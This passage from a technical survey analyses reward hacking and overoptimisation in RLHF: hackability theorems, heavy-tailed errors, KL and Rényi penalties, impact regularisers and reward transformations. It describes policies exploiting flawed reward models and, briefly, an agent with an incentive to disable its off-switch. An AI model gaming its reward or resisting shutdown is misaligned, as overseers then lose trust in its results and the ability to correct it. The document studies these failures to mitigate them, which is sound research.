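Suppose developers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step that makes an angle φ with the proxy cannot reduce the true reward if φ + θ is at most 90°. The step's proxy gain per unit of distance is ‖R‖ cos φ, where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's direction, so the rule is to stop as soon as

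(proxy gain of the next step) / (distance the policy moves) < ‖R‖ sin θ.

In the example, ‖R‖ is 1.12 and sin θ is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.89. The first stretch gains 1.12 per unit of distance and the stretch along the edge gains 0.5, so the rule stops training at the edge and keeps all of the true gain. The rule can also stop training too early. If people had really wanted the flattery, stopping at the edge would have given up 0.125 of a possible gain of 0.75. If the developers had known that the true reward was within 26° of the proxy, the rule would have let training run to the end, because no true reward that close to the proxy could decrease along the edge.

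Karwowski and colleagues tested the account on grid worlds and other small simulated problems with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 trials. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models. The rule also needs an upper limit on θ, and it may give no protection if that limit is too low.

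If we treat rewards as vectors, an intermediary helps when it turns the proxy reward towards the true one. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes only the vector's length. Without a KL penalty, this leaves the best policy unchanged, but with one, it has the same effect as changing β. A useful rewrite has to change some rewards relative to others, and its designer needs some idea of the direction in which the proxy is wrong.

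### Why almost no proxy is completely safe

If raising a proxy could never lower the true reward, a developer would not need a rule for when to stop optimising it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when such a proxy exists. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, even if one ranks two policies as equal and the other does not.

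The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding can also be harmless or harmful. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, equal rewards rank the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

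These cases are safe only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can clean a room with some probability, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. The first policy has the higher proxy reward (1 against 0.9) but the lower true reward (1 against 1.9).

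Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. If the available policies leave room for small adjustments in every direction, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. This is because, when two rewards increase in different directions, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets still leave room for such adjustments.

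For finite sets of policies, by contrast, the second theorem states that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither rates all the policies the same nor merely copies the true ranking. The original version required only two policies with different action frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this is not enough. With just two such policies, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or rate them equally, and none of these meets all three conditions. The same failure occurs whenever all the policies' frequencies lie on a single line. The corrected theorem excludes that case, so it needs at least three policies.

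The proof starts from the true reward and gradually turns it until two policies tie for the first time. At that point those two policies score the same, but no pair has yet switched order. If the policies lie on a line, they all tie at the same moment and the reward becomes useless. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the correction as minor, since real sets of policies easily meet the extra condition.

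The first theorem limits what an intermediary can achieve. It applies to language models because the probabilities with which they choose words can be adjusted continuously. If a rewritten reward still ranks any policies differently from the true reward, it will therefore be hackable, however it was produced. Rewriting can make the reversals smaller or harder for training to reach, but it cannot remove them all without recovering the true ranking. The second theorem applies to a choice among a few finished models, where a coarser score that treats close candidates as equal might be safe. But its proof constructs the safe proxy from the true reward, so it does not show how to find one when the true reward is unknown.

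Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very demanding. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never encounter it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change and earn a low score for it, but this reversal is not a practical concern. A hackable proxy therefore will not necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

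*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers care about. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, and it counts optimising such a proxy as reward hacking only when the resulting policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. In the earlier example of the crashing program, the correlation across the reference policy's replies is 0.41. Training at β = 0.5 counts as reward hacking because it lowers the true reward from 0.32 to 0.24, whereas training at β = 1 raises it to 0.36. A rewritten reward can meet this standard without matching the true ranking everywhere, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that their repaired reward meets it under the assumptions of their theorem.

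### Rewarding the means as well as the end

Some errors in a learned reward arise because people choose some things for their own sake and others as a means to something else. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even slightly confusing means with ends can do great harm.

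The example has three states. The starting state gives no reward, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability, say one in fifteen. Success leads to a preparatory state with a reward of −1 per step. From there the agent can move to the goal, which gives a reward of 20, and then back to the start. A full round takes 17 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 per step. The agent can also remain in the preparatory state indefinitely.

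Suppose that the proxy gives a reward of 2 for the preparatory state because people value reaching it. A full round yields 22 in 17 steps, or 1.29 per step, but staying in the preparatory state yields 2 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, which is the worst possible result. This happens even though the proxy is wrong about only one state and still gives the goal a much higher reward than the other two.

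An even smaller error can keep the agent in the preparatory state. Suppose the proxy is a weighted average of the reward for being in a state and the value of being there, which includes the rewards the agent can expect to earn later. With these numbers, a weight of about 13% on value is enough. Geometrically, the policies form a region so flat near its best corner that turning the reward slightly moves the optimum to a different corner.

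The standard way of learning rewards can produce this mixture. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they may consider where each clip is heading as well as what happens in it, but the usual model attributes their preference entirely to what happens in the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider where the behaviour is heading when they judge single steps, and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind therefore brings the learned reward closer to the states' values instead of their true rewards.

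In an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, an agent with a learned reward similarly climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. The therapist could keep asking for short abstentions and never build up to the longer ones that would cure the patient and end the sessions.

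A task is vulnerable when its high-reward states are hard to revisit and the states leading towards them are easy to revisit but give little reward themselves. A model that writes one answer and stops has no such state to return to, so the danger is greater for agents that act over many steps. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to later work. They also note that mixing does no harm if the learned reward measures how much worse each action is than the best available one, because the optimal policy is unchanged. However, agents trained on approximations of that measure have done poorly.

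### Small errors on average

A reward model can also be almost perfect on its training data and still produce a bad policy. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Of the reference policy's responses, 99.9% have a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. The remaining 0.1% are worthless, with a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 1. The proxy's average error is only 0.001. With the KL penalty at β = 1, the optimal policy gives worthless responses 0.16% of the time. At β = 0.1 the share is 13%. At β = 0.05, a value developers use in practice, it is 96%, and the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.02.

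The average error describes the reference policy's responses, and training moved the policy to responses that the average had barely counted.

Cross and colleagues prove a stronger result. They model the states of the world as points in a box and the true reward as a continuous function of them. Developers test the proxy on sampled states and accept it if large disagreements with the true reward are rare enough. However strict the test, some proxy passes it and leads to the worst state in the limit of strong optimisation. One such proxy matches the true reward except for a spike at the worst state, which gives that state the highest score and is thin enough for the test to miss.

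With a finite number of states, a single error in the proxy can be enough to cause disaster. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches. People rate its four settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for the setting that makes two trains crash. A proxy that agrees on the three safe settings but scores the crash 1 leads the agent to cause it. If people regard several states as perfect, disaster is certain only if the proxy is wrong about all of them as well as the worst state, so larger errors become tolerable.

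These results show that disastrous proxies exist, so a test score alone cannot guarantee that a proxy is well aligned. Cross and colleagues stress that the results do not show how likely training is to produce a disastrous proxy. A spike at exactly the worst state is an unnatural function, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The practical risk therefore depends on which functions neural networks tend to learn, and the model includes no assumption about that.

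Limiting the policy gives a firmer assurance. If the trained policy gives each response at most k times as often as the reference policy does, its average error is at most k times as large. Best-of-n meets this limit with k = n, because a response must be among the n draws to be chosen. In the example, best-of-10 gives a worthless response about 1% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63%. Choosing at random from the top tenth of responses by score meets the limit with k = 10. An agent that chooses this way is called a quantiliser. Cross and colleagues suggest such designs as an alternative to full maximisation.

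A proxy with a small average error remains a good guide as long as the policy stays close enough to the behaviour on which developers measured that error. The KL penalty keeps the policy close only on average, so the trained policy can still give particular responses far more often than the reference policy does. In the example at β = 0.05, it gives worthless responses 957 times as often.

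## Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF is the most widely used intermediary. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the penalty lowers the reward for each token by

β · log(π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far)).

Summed over a whole response, these amounts give the KL term that RLHF includes in the reward. If the reference policy would choose a token 1% of the time and the trained policy chooses it 50% of the time, the log ratio is 3.9. At β = 0.05, the penalty for that token is about 0.2 points. A token that training has made less likely has a negative log ratio, so it adds to the reward.

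The rewritten reward therefore changes as the policy changes. In the example of the crashing program, training at β = 1 makes the apology 5.9 times as likely as before, so a penalty of 1.77 points lowers its score from 3 to 1.23. The explanation and the hint become less likely, so they receive bonuses that raise their scores from 1 and 0 to 1.23. Every response now has the same rewritten reward, and the agent can't increase its reward by shifting further.

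### What the penalty protects and what it costs

The penalty guards against the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the damage these errors can do. If the reward model learned from the reference policy's responses to the same prompts, with a root-mean-square error of ε, then the trained policy's average proxy reward differs from its average true reward by at most ε√(1 + χ²). Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference policy's responses, minus one. It can be large even when the KL divergence is small, because squaring the ratio gives much more weight to responses that training has made far more common.

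However, the penalty depends on how rare a response was under the reference policy, regardless of its quality. Suppose the reference policy would write a brilliant proof once in a billion attempts, and a particular string of gibberish equally rarely. If the trained policy produces either of them half the time, the log ratio is about 20, which makes the penalty about 1 point at β = 0.05. A penalty strong enough to rule out the gibberish also rules out the proof, unless the reward model scores the proof higher.

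Training code also has to estimate the divergence from sampled responses. A few extreme log ratios can make the estimate unstable, so developers often clip each one to a range from −τ to τ. Tang and colleagues show that this reduces the noise but introduces an error that more samples do not remove. Clipping also weakens the penalty where the policy has moved furthest. With τ = 5, the penalty for the gibberish would fall from 1 point to 0.25.

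### Light and heavy tails

The main objection to the KL penalty concerns rare, very large errors. The proxy reward U is the sum of the true reward V and an error X, both of which vary across the reference policy's responses. The error has a light tail if the chance of it exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a bell curve. It has a heavy tail if that chance falls more slowly than every exponential, for instance as 1/x³. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a few extreme days can largely determine the return over a decade.

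If the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true reward V, optimising the proxy U = V + X also increases the true reward. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because the second factor is independent of V, the true reward has the same distribution as if developers had trained on V itself at the same β. Like the independent noise in the discussion of the gold-model experiment, the error inflates the proxy without reducing the true gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under these conditions the true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that it has no upper bound.

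With a heavy-tailed error that argument fails, because the average of exp(X/β) is infinite at every β and no optimal policy exists. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then has an average proxy reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen limit, however small. To construct one, take a high score t and raise the chance of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score, and it costs a divergence of roughly

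(c/t) · log((c/t) / P(score above t)).

If the probability of high scores falls exponentially with t, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the penalty stays roughly constant. If the probability falls only as a power of t, the logarithm grows like log t and the penalty approaches zero as t rises.

A discrete example needs only one bad output. Suppose ordinary responses have true and proxy rewards of 1 each, and one worthless output has a true reward of 0 and a very high proxy reward s. The reference policy produces that output with probability 1/s³. In each row below, that probability rises to 10/s, which adds about 10 to the average proxy reward.

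| Score of the worthless output | Reference frequency | New frequency | KL divergence | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 0.9999 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.999999 |

The more extreme the error, the less divergence the same proxy gain requires. If the output's reference frequency were e^(−s), the gain of 10 would require a divergence of about 10 in every row. The true reward hardly changes because almost all responses are the same as before. A developer who looked only at the proxy reward and the divergence would see a huge improvement with very little divergence, but users would see no improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

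These policies show what a small divergence permits, but they do not maximise the penalised reward. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the first row produces the worthless output almost every time, because the output's score of 1,000 far exceeds the penalty of 21 for making a one-in-a-billion output certain. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence at a target. Kwa and colleagues expect the true reward to end near its starting level even then, because the agent gains more learned reward from extreme exploits than from better ordinary answers at the same divergence.

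### Whether real errors have heavy tails

To see whether this happens in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, but the one from the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous.

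They also searched directly for sequences that the larger reward model scored too highly. The highest-scoring one reached 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The chat model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only 0.02. A stronger search might find worse sequences, but none of these results resemble those in the table above.

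Yet the gold-model experiments found overoptimisation in similar reward models. If the errors are light-tailed, the independence assumption must fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so under strong selection the average true reward cannot rise above 1. Light-tailed errors can therefore still cause overoptimisation if the reward model makes its largest errors on mediocre answers.

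### Strong, weak and benign cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguished weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law by the tail of the error distribution, but assumed that the error was independent of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption and add a benign case. They model optimisation as keeping only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold.

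| Case | True reward as the threshold rises | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed true reward, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, but its correlation with the proxy fades | Both follow bell curves, and the true reward varies more than the error |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed true reward, heavy-tailed independent error |
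| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest where the true reward is lowest |

In the benign case, a fading correlation need not be alarming. If the true reward has four times the variance of an independent error, each further proxy point brings about 0.8 points of true reward, however high the threshold. The correlation still fades because the remaining proxy scores bunch just above the threshold, leaving little variation for the true reward to follow. This holds for bell curves even if the error depends on the true reward.

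For the strong case, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the true reward averages 1 and low values tend to come with large errors. In one version, the average true reward above a high threshold m is about 1/m², or 0.0025 at m = 20. A lighter tail makes the true reward fall faster in this example, the reverse of what happens when the error is independent. So how errors depend on quality can matter as much as their size. The four cases describe the limit of strong selection, so they do not determine whether the true reward rises first.

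### Penalising rare responses more heavily

A bounded reward would rule out the catastrophic case, and capping the score is one way to bound it. Another reply keeps the score and changes the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log(average of (π/π_ref)^α over the reference policy's responses),

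with α above 1. As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). Raising the ratio to a power makes a large increase in one rare response expensive even if the policy seldom gives it. In the three rows of the table of worthless outputs, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the order-2 divergence rises from 11.5 to 16.1 to 20.7.

At order 2, the gain is limited because no policy's average proxy reward can exceed the reference policy's by more than √χ² times the standard deviation of the reference scores. In the first row that standard deviation is 0.03, so a policy with an order-2 divergence of 1 can gain at most 0.04 from the worthless output, compared with 10 under the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues prove similar limits for a family of heavy-tailed rewards.

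Under KL, the optimal policy gives each response a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Under the order-2 constraint, the weight is proportional to how far the score exceeds a threshold, and responses below the threshold get no weight. At β = 1, KL training multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 8,100 if it scores nine points higher. If the two responses lie ten points and one point above the threshold, the order-2 constraint multiplies those odds by only ten.

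Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Because ordinary reward models look light-tailed, they made the proxy's tail heavier by raising the magnitude of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserved the ranking. They used a separate reward model as the gold reward. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, whereas under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it typically rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when they trained a policy to attack a reward model with token strings that didn't have to make sense.

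The experiments used the same coefficient for every penalty. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence for the same policy, so policies trained with a Rényi penalty were penalised more strongly, which may partly explain their stability. The theorem limits the gain in proxy reward but doesn't ensure that any of that gain is a real improvement.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

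*Correlated Proxies* connects the penalty to the true reward itself. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

In the example of the crashing program, ρ is 0.41. For the policy trained at β = 1, the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.034, and it actually rises by 0.035. At β = 0.5, the bound guarantees only that the true reward falls by at most 0.088, and it actually falls by 0.082. To use the bound, developers need to estimate ρ, which requires some true rewards for ordinary behaviour but none for the optimised policy.

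For an agent that acts over many steps, χ² in this formula compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only their choices within each situation, and small changes in those choices can add up. If the base policy makes an irreversible mistake with probability 0.1% per step and the trained policy with probability 1%, the KL divergence per step is only 0.014. But after a hundred steps, the trained policy has a 63% chance of having made the mistake, compared with 10% for the base policy.

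One of the paper's test environments simulates patients with diabetes, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, yet the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. To detect such drift, the researchers train a second network to distinguish situations that the agent reaches from those that the base policy reaches. They then subtract a penalty that grows with the estimated ratio of how often the agent reaches a situation to how often the base policy does. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

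| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, a KL penalty on situations and actions reached −48.9, so most of the improvement came from including situations and little from replacing KL with χ². These figures are medians for whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward, and a developer could not pick that strength without knowing the true reward. In the pandemic task, even the better penalties recovered only a small part of the possible gain.

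For a chat model that writes one answer and stops, the two kinds of comparison are identical. In that setting, the χ² penalty scored 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL and 16.37 for the base policy. The researchers expect the distinction to matter once language models train over long conversations or with tools.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

All these penalties need a trusted policy for comparison, whereas attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes it for hand-written rewards that omit side effects such as broken equipment. Breaking a machine interferes with many goals, so an agent that stays able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will probably also stay able to pursue the right one after its designers correct the reward.

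The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most that the agent could go on to earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards discounted, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The rewritten reward is

R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Suppose a robot could earn 10, 8 and 6 under three auxiliary rewards if it did nothing for a moment. Shoving a crate into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, changes these values to 10, 2 and 0. The changes add up to 12, half of the original total of 24, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty for the shove is about a third of a point. Stepping around the crate changes only the first value, to 9, and the penalty is 0.03.

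The penalty covers increases as well as decreases because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not apply. But comparing single steps can miss the effect. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step that the agent remains on, with each later step worth 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the difference is only 1. Predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing for several steps fixes this, but it requires a model of the environment.

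Agents that planned with such a model avoided all the side effects tested in five small grid worlds. They also finished their tasks in four of those worlds. In the off-switch world, avoiding the side effect meant accepting shutdown before they could reach the goal. An agent without such a model still disabled the off-switch. In the crate task, five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and change. On one task, an agent with a single learned auxiliary reward caused 39% of the side effects that ordinary training did and earned 11% more reward. Results on other tasks were weaker. On one, the agent removed only a quarter of the side effects, and on another it removed 37% but earned less reward. When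 λ was too high, the agent stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, and the researchers could not explain why.

Doing nothing is also a poor standard of safety for some tasks. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a driving agent that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may also collect its reward and then put the vase back to reduce its penalty. Attainable utility preservation avoids this by making a new comparison at every step, but it then removes the incentive to undo harm. An agent that opens a door on its way out is penalised once for the vase that the wind will knock over, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

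In chaotic environments, almost any action changes the future greatly. A high λ then stops the agent from acting, while a low one allows real damage. Lindner and colleagues add that this problem would be worse for agents with better predictions, since they would foresee more of the consequences. The penalty also doesn't distinguish beneficial changes from harmful ones, so someone still has to specify which changes matter. And it would not correct the apology's score in the crashing-program example, because an unhelpful reply need not change what the agent could achieve afterwards.

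The method gives no principled way to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts λ during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. It also replaces the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers.

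## Bending the reward so that high scores count for less

The KL penalty leaves the reward model's score unchanged and subtracts an amount for moving away from the reference policy. An intermediary can also pass the score through a curve that flattens towards the top, so that turning a bad response into a good one earns much more than improving a good one. One reason to do this is that users gain little from improvements to an answer that already solves their problem. Another is that high scores are less reliable, because selecting for them favours responses that the reward model overrates.

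The simplest way to make high scores count for less is to cap the reward, but where to set the cap depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues instead derive a smooth curve and a rule for where it should bend.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

The derivation starts from what training ought to produce. Suppose that each response is either good or not. A natural target is the policy that results from sampling the reference policy repeatedly and keeping only the good responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of response y under this policy is proportional to

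π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y).

Raising the second factor, P(good | x, y), to the power 1/β makes the selection stricter when β is below 1. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty leads to a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(u/β). To match the two, exp(u/β) must equal P(good | x, y)^(1/β), so the reward should be u = log P(good | x, y).

It remains to define "good". If labellers had marked single responses as good or bad, a reward model could learn the probability directly. The Bradley-Terry model gives probabilities only for comparisons, so Wang and colleagues count a response as good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. With r_ref(x) for the score of that response, the probability is σ(r − r_ref), and the rewritten reward is

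r̃(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The unknown constant C(x) appears in both scores and cancels, so the zero point no longer matters.

Under this formula with β = 1, the trained policy produces a response as often as that response would win one comparison with the reference response. With β = 0.05, the response has to win twenty independent comparisons in a row.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by log(999) − log(99), or about 2.3 points, so at β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 10. Training on the transformed rewards, log 0.99 and log 0.999, multiplies those odds by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A reward model probably can't reliably tell two such responses apart, so a tenfold shift would mostly amplify noise.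 At β = 0.05, the two factors would be about 10²⁰ and 1.2.

If the explanation is the reference response in the example of the crashing program, the transformed rewards are −1.31 for the hint, −0.69 for the explanation and −0.13 for the apology. The apology's raw lead over the explanation was twice the explanation's lead over the hint, but after the transformation the two leads are nearly equal. The table compares the optimal policies.

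| β | Share of apologies, raw score | Share of apologies, transformed | True reward, raw score | True reward, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The true reward peaks higher and later under the transformed reward, but it still falls afterwards. Weaker optimisation doesn't fully explain the improvement. At β = 0.5, the policy trained on the transformed reward has a KL divergence of 0.42 from the reference policy, and a policy trained on the raw score to the same divergence has a lower true reward of 0.38.

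The last row shows the limit of the method. No response can gain more than log 2 over the reference response, so training can multiply a response's odds against the reference by at most 2^(1/β). That bound is 2 at β = 1 but about a million at β = 0.05.

### Choosing the reference response

The transformed reward is almost a straight line well below the reference score and almost flat well above it. If the reference score is too high, nearly every response falls on the straight part and the transformation has almost no effect. If the reference score is too low, the reward levels off before the policy has learned much. In the example at β = 0.5, using the apology as the reference response lowers the true reward from 0.46 to 0.30.

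Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good, that the policy can reach, and that falls in the range where the reward model is reliable. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 responses. In the example, this is the explanation's score. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that".

They tested the method on conversations that people had labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models of 220 million parameters and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. They trained policies at several strengths of KL penalty and evaluated them with a larger reward model not used in training and with a bigger PaLM 2 model that compared pairs of responses. By both measures, the transformed reward produced better policies at every divergence from the starting policy.

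Policies trained on the transformed reward gave fewer responses with very high scores and fewer with very low ones. Under the raw reward, a one-point gain counts the same on every prompt. After the transformation, it counts for almost nothing on prompts the policy already handles well and for almost a full point on prompts it handles badly. These policies also relied less on two shortcuts. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness score tended to turn answers into lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness score often told users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

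Neither step of the method worked on its own. Subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, as the theory predicts, because a constant for each prompt doesn't affect the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid alone did worse than using the raw reward.

The evidence is incomplete because no people judged the outputs. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share any bias from the labellers.

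### Adding several rewards together

Developers often want a response to be good in several ways at once, and they usually add up the separate scores. A very high score for one quality can then make up for a poor score on another. Adding log-sigmoid rewards has a different effect, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product:

log P(helpful) + log P(harmless) = log P(helpful and harmless).

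The sum therefore acts as a logical AND.

In Wang and colleagues' example, one response beats the reference response 90% of the time on each of two qualities. Another beats it 45% of the time on the first quality and 99% on the second. The raw scores add up to 4.4 for each response, so training on the raw sum favours neither. The products of the two win rates are 0.81 and 0.45, so training on the transformed sum at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the balanced response relative to the other by 1.8.

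The equation assumes that, for a given response, judgements of the two qualities are independent, which may not be true. Suppose a user asks about drug doses. Half the labellers think the user is a nurse and find the answer both helpful and harmless, while the other half find it neither. The probability that a labeller finds the answer both helpful and harmless is therefore 50%, but multiplying the two separate probabilities of 50% gives only 25%.

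Wang and colleagues compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. The transformed sum won more often under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n with up to 191 samples. At low divergence, where there was little reward hacking, they attributed the advantage to the AND effect. The advantage grew at high divergence, where the raw sum led to severe hacking. The reference scores replace the weights, because a lower reference for one quality makes its reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

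The idea that gains should count for less and losses for more has a long history in economics, and Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow it directly. Their curve has a threshold τ. In the version that they recommend, a score r becomes

log(r − τ + 1) above the threshold, and

k(r − τ) below it,

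where k sets how heavily low scores count. Suppose one reply scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for each. The plain sums are equal. With τ = 0 and k = 2 applied to harmlessness alone, the totals become −2 and 0.9.

The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with these settings. Excluding ties, a language model judge preferred it to a model trained on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. Results depended heavily on the parameters. With k = 1, the model became evasive and its win rate for helpfulness fell to 7%. The threshold is also the same for every prompt, so the curve remains sensitive to the reward model's arbitrary constants.

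The paper also reports results for a curve applied to the helpfulness score. One setting of this curve only adds 3 to every score, which changes neither the ranking nor the optimal policy. Yet the model trained with that setting won 75% of test-set comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness, exactly the same as with the recommended curve. Chance differences between training runs, or the effect of a constant on early training, may therefore explain as much of the result as the curve does.

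The approach predates its use in language models. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, gave simulated agents a task and a separate penalty for side effects. They transformed each objective's score x, using log(x + 1) for gains and 1 − exp(−x) for losses, and added the results. A loss of 3 (x = −3) then counts as −19, while a gain of 3 counts as 1.4.

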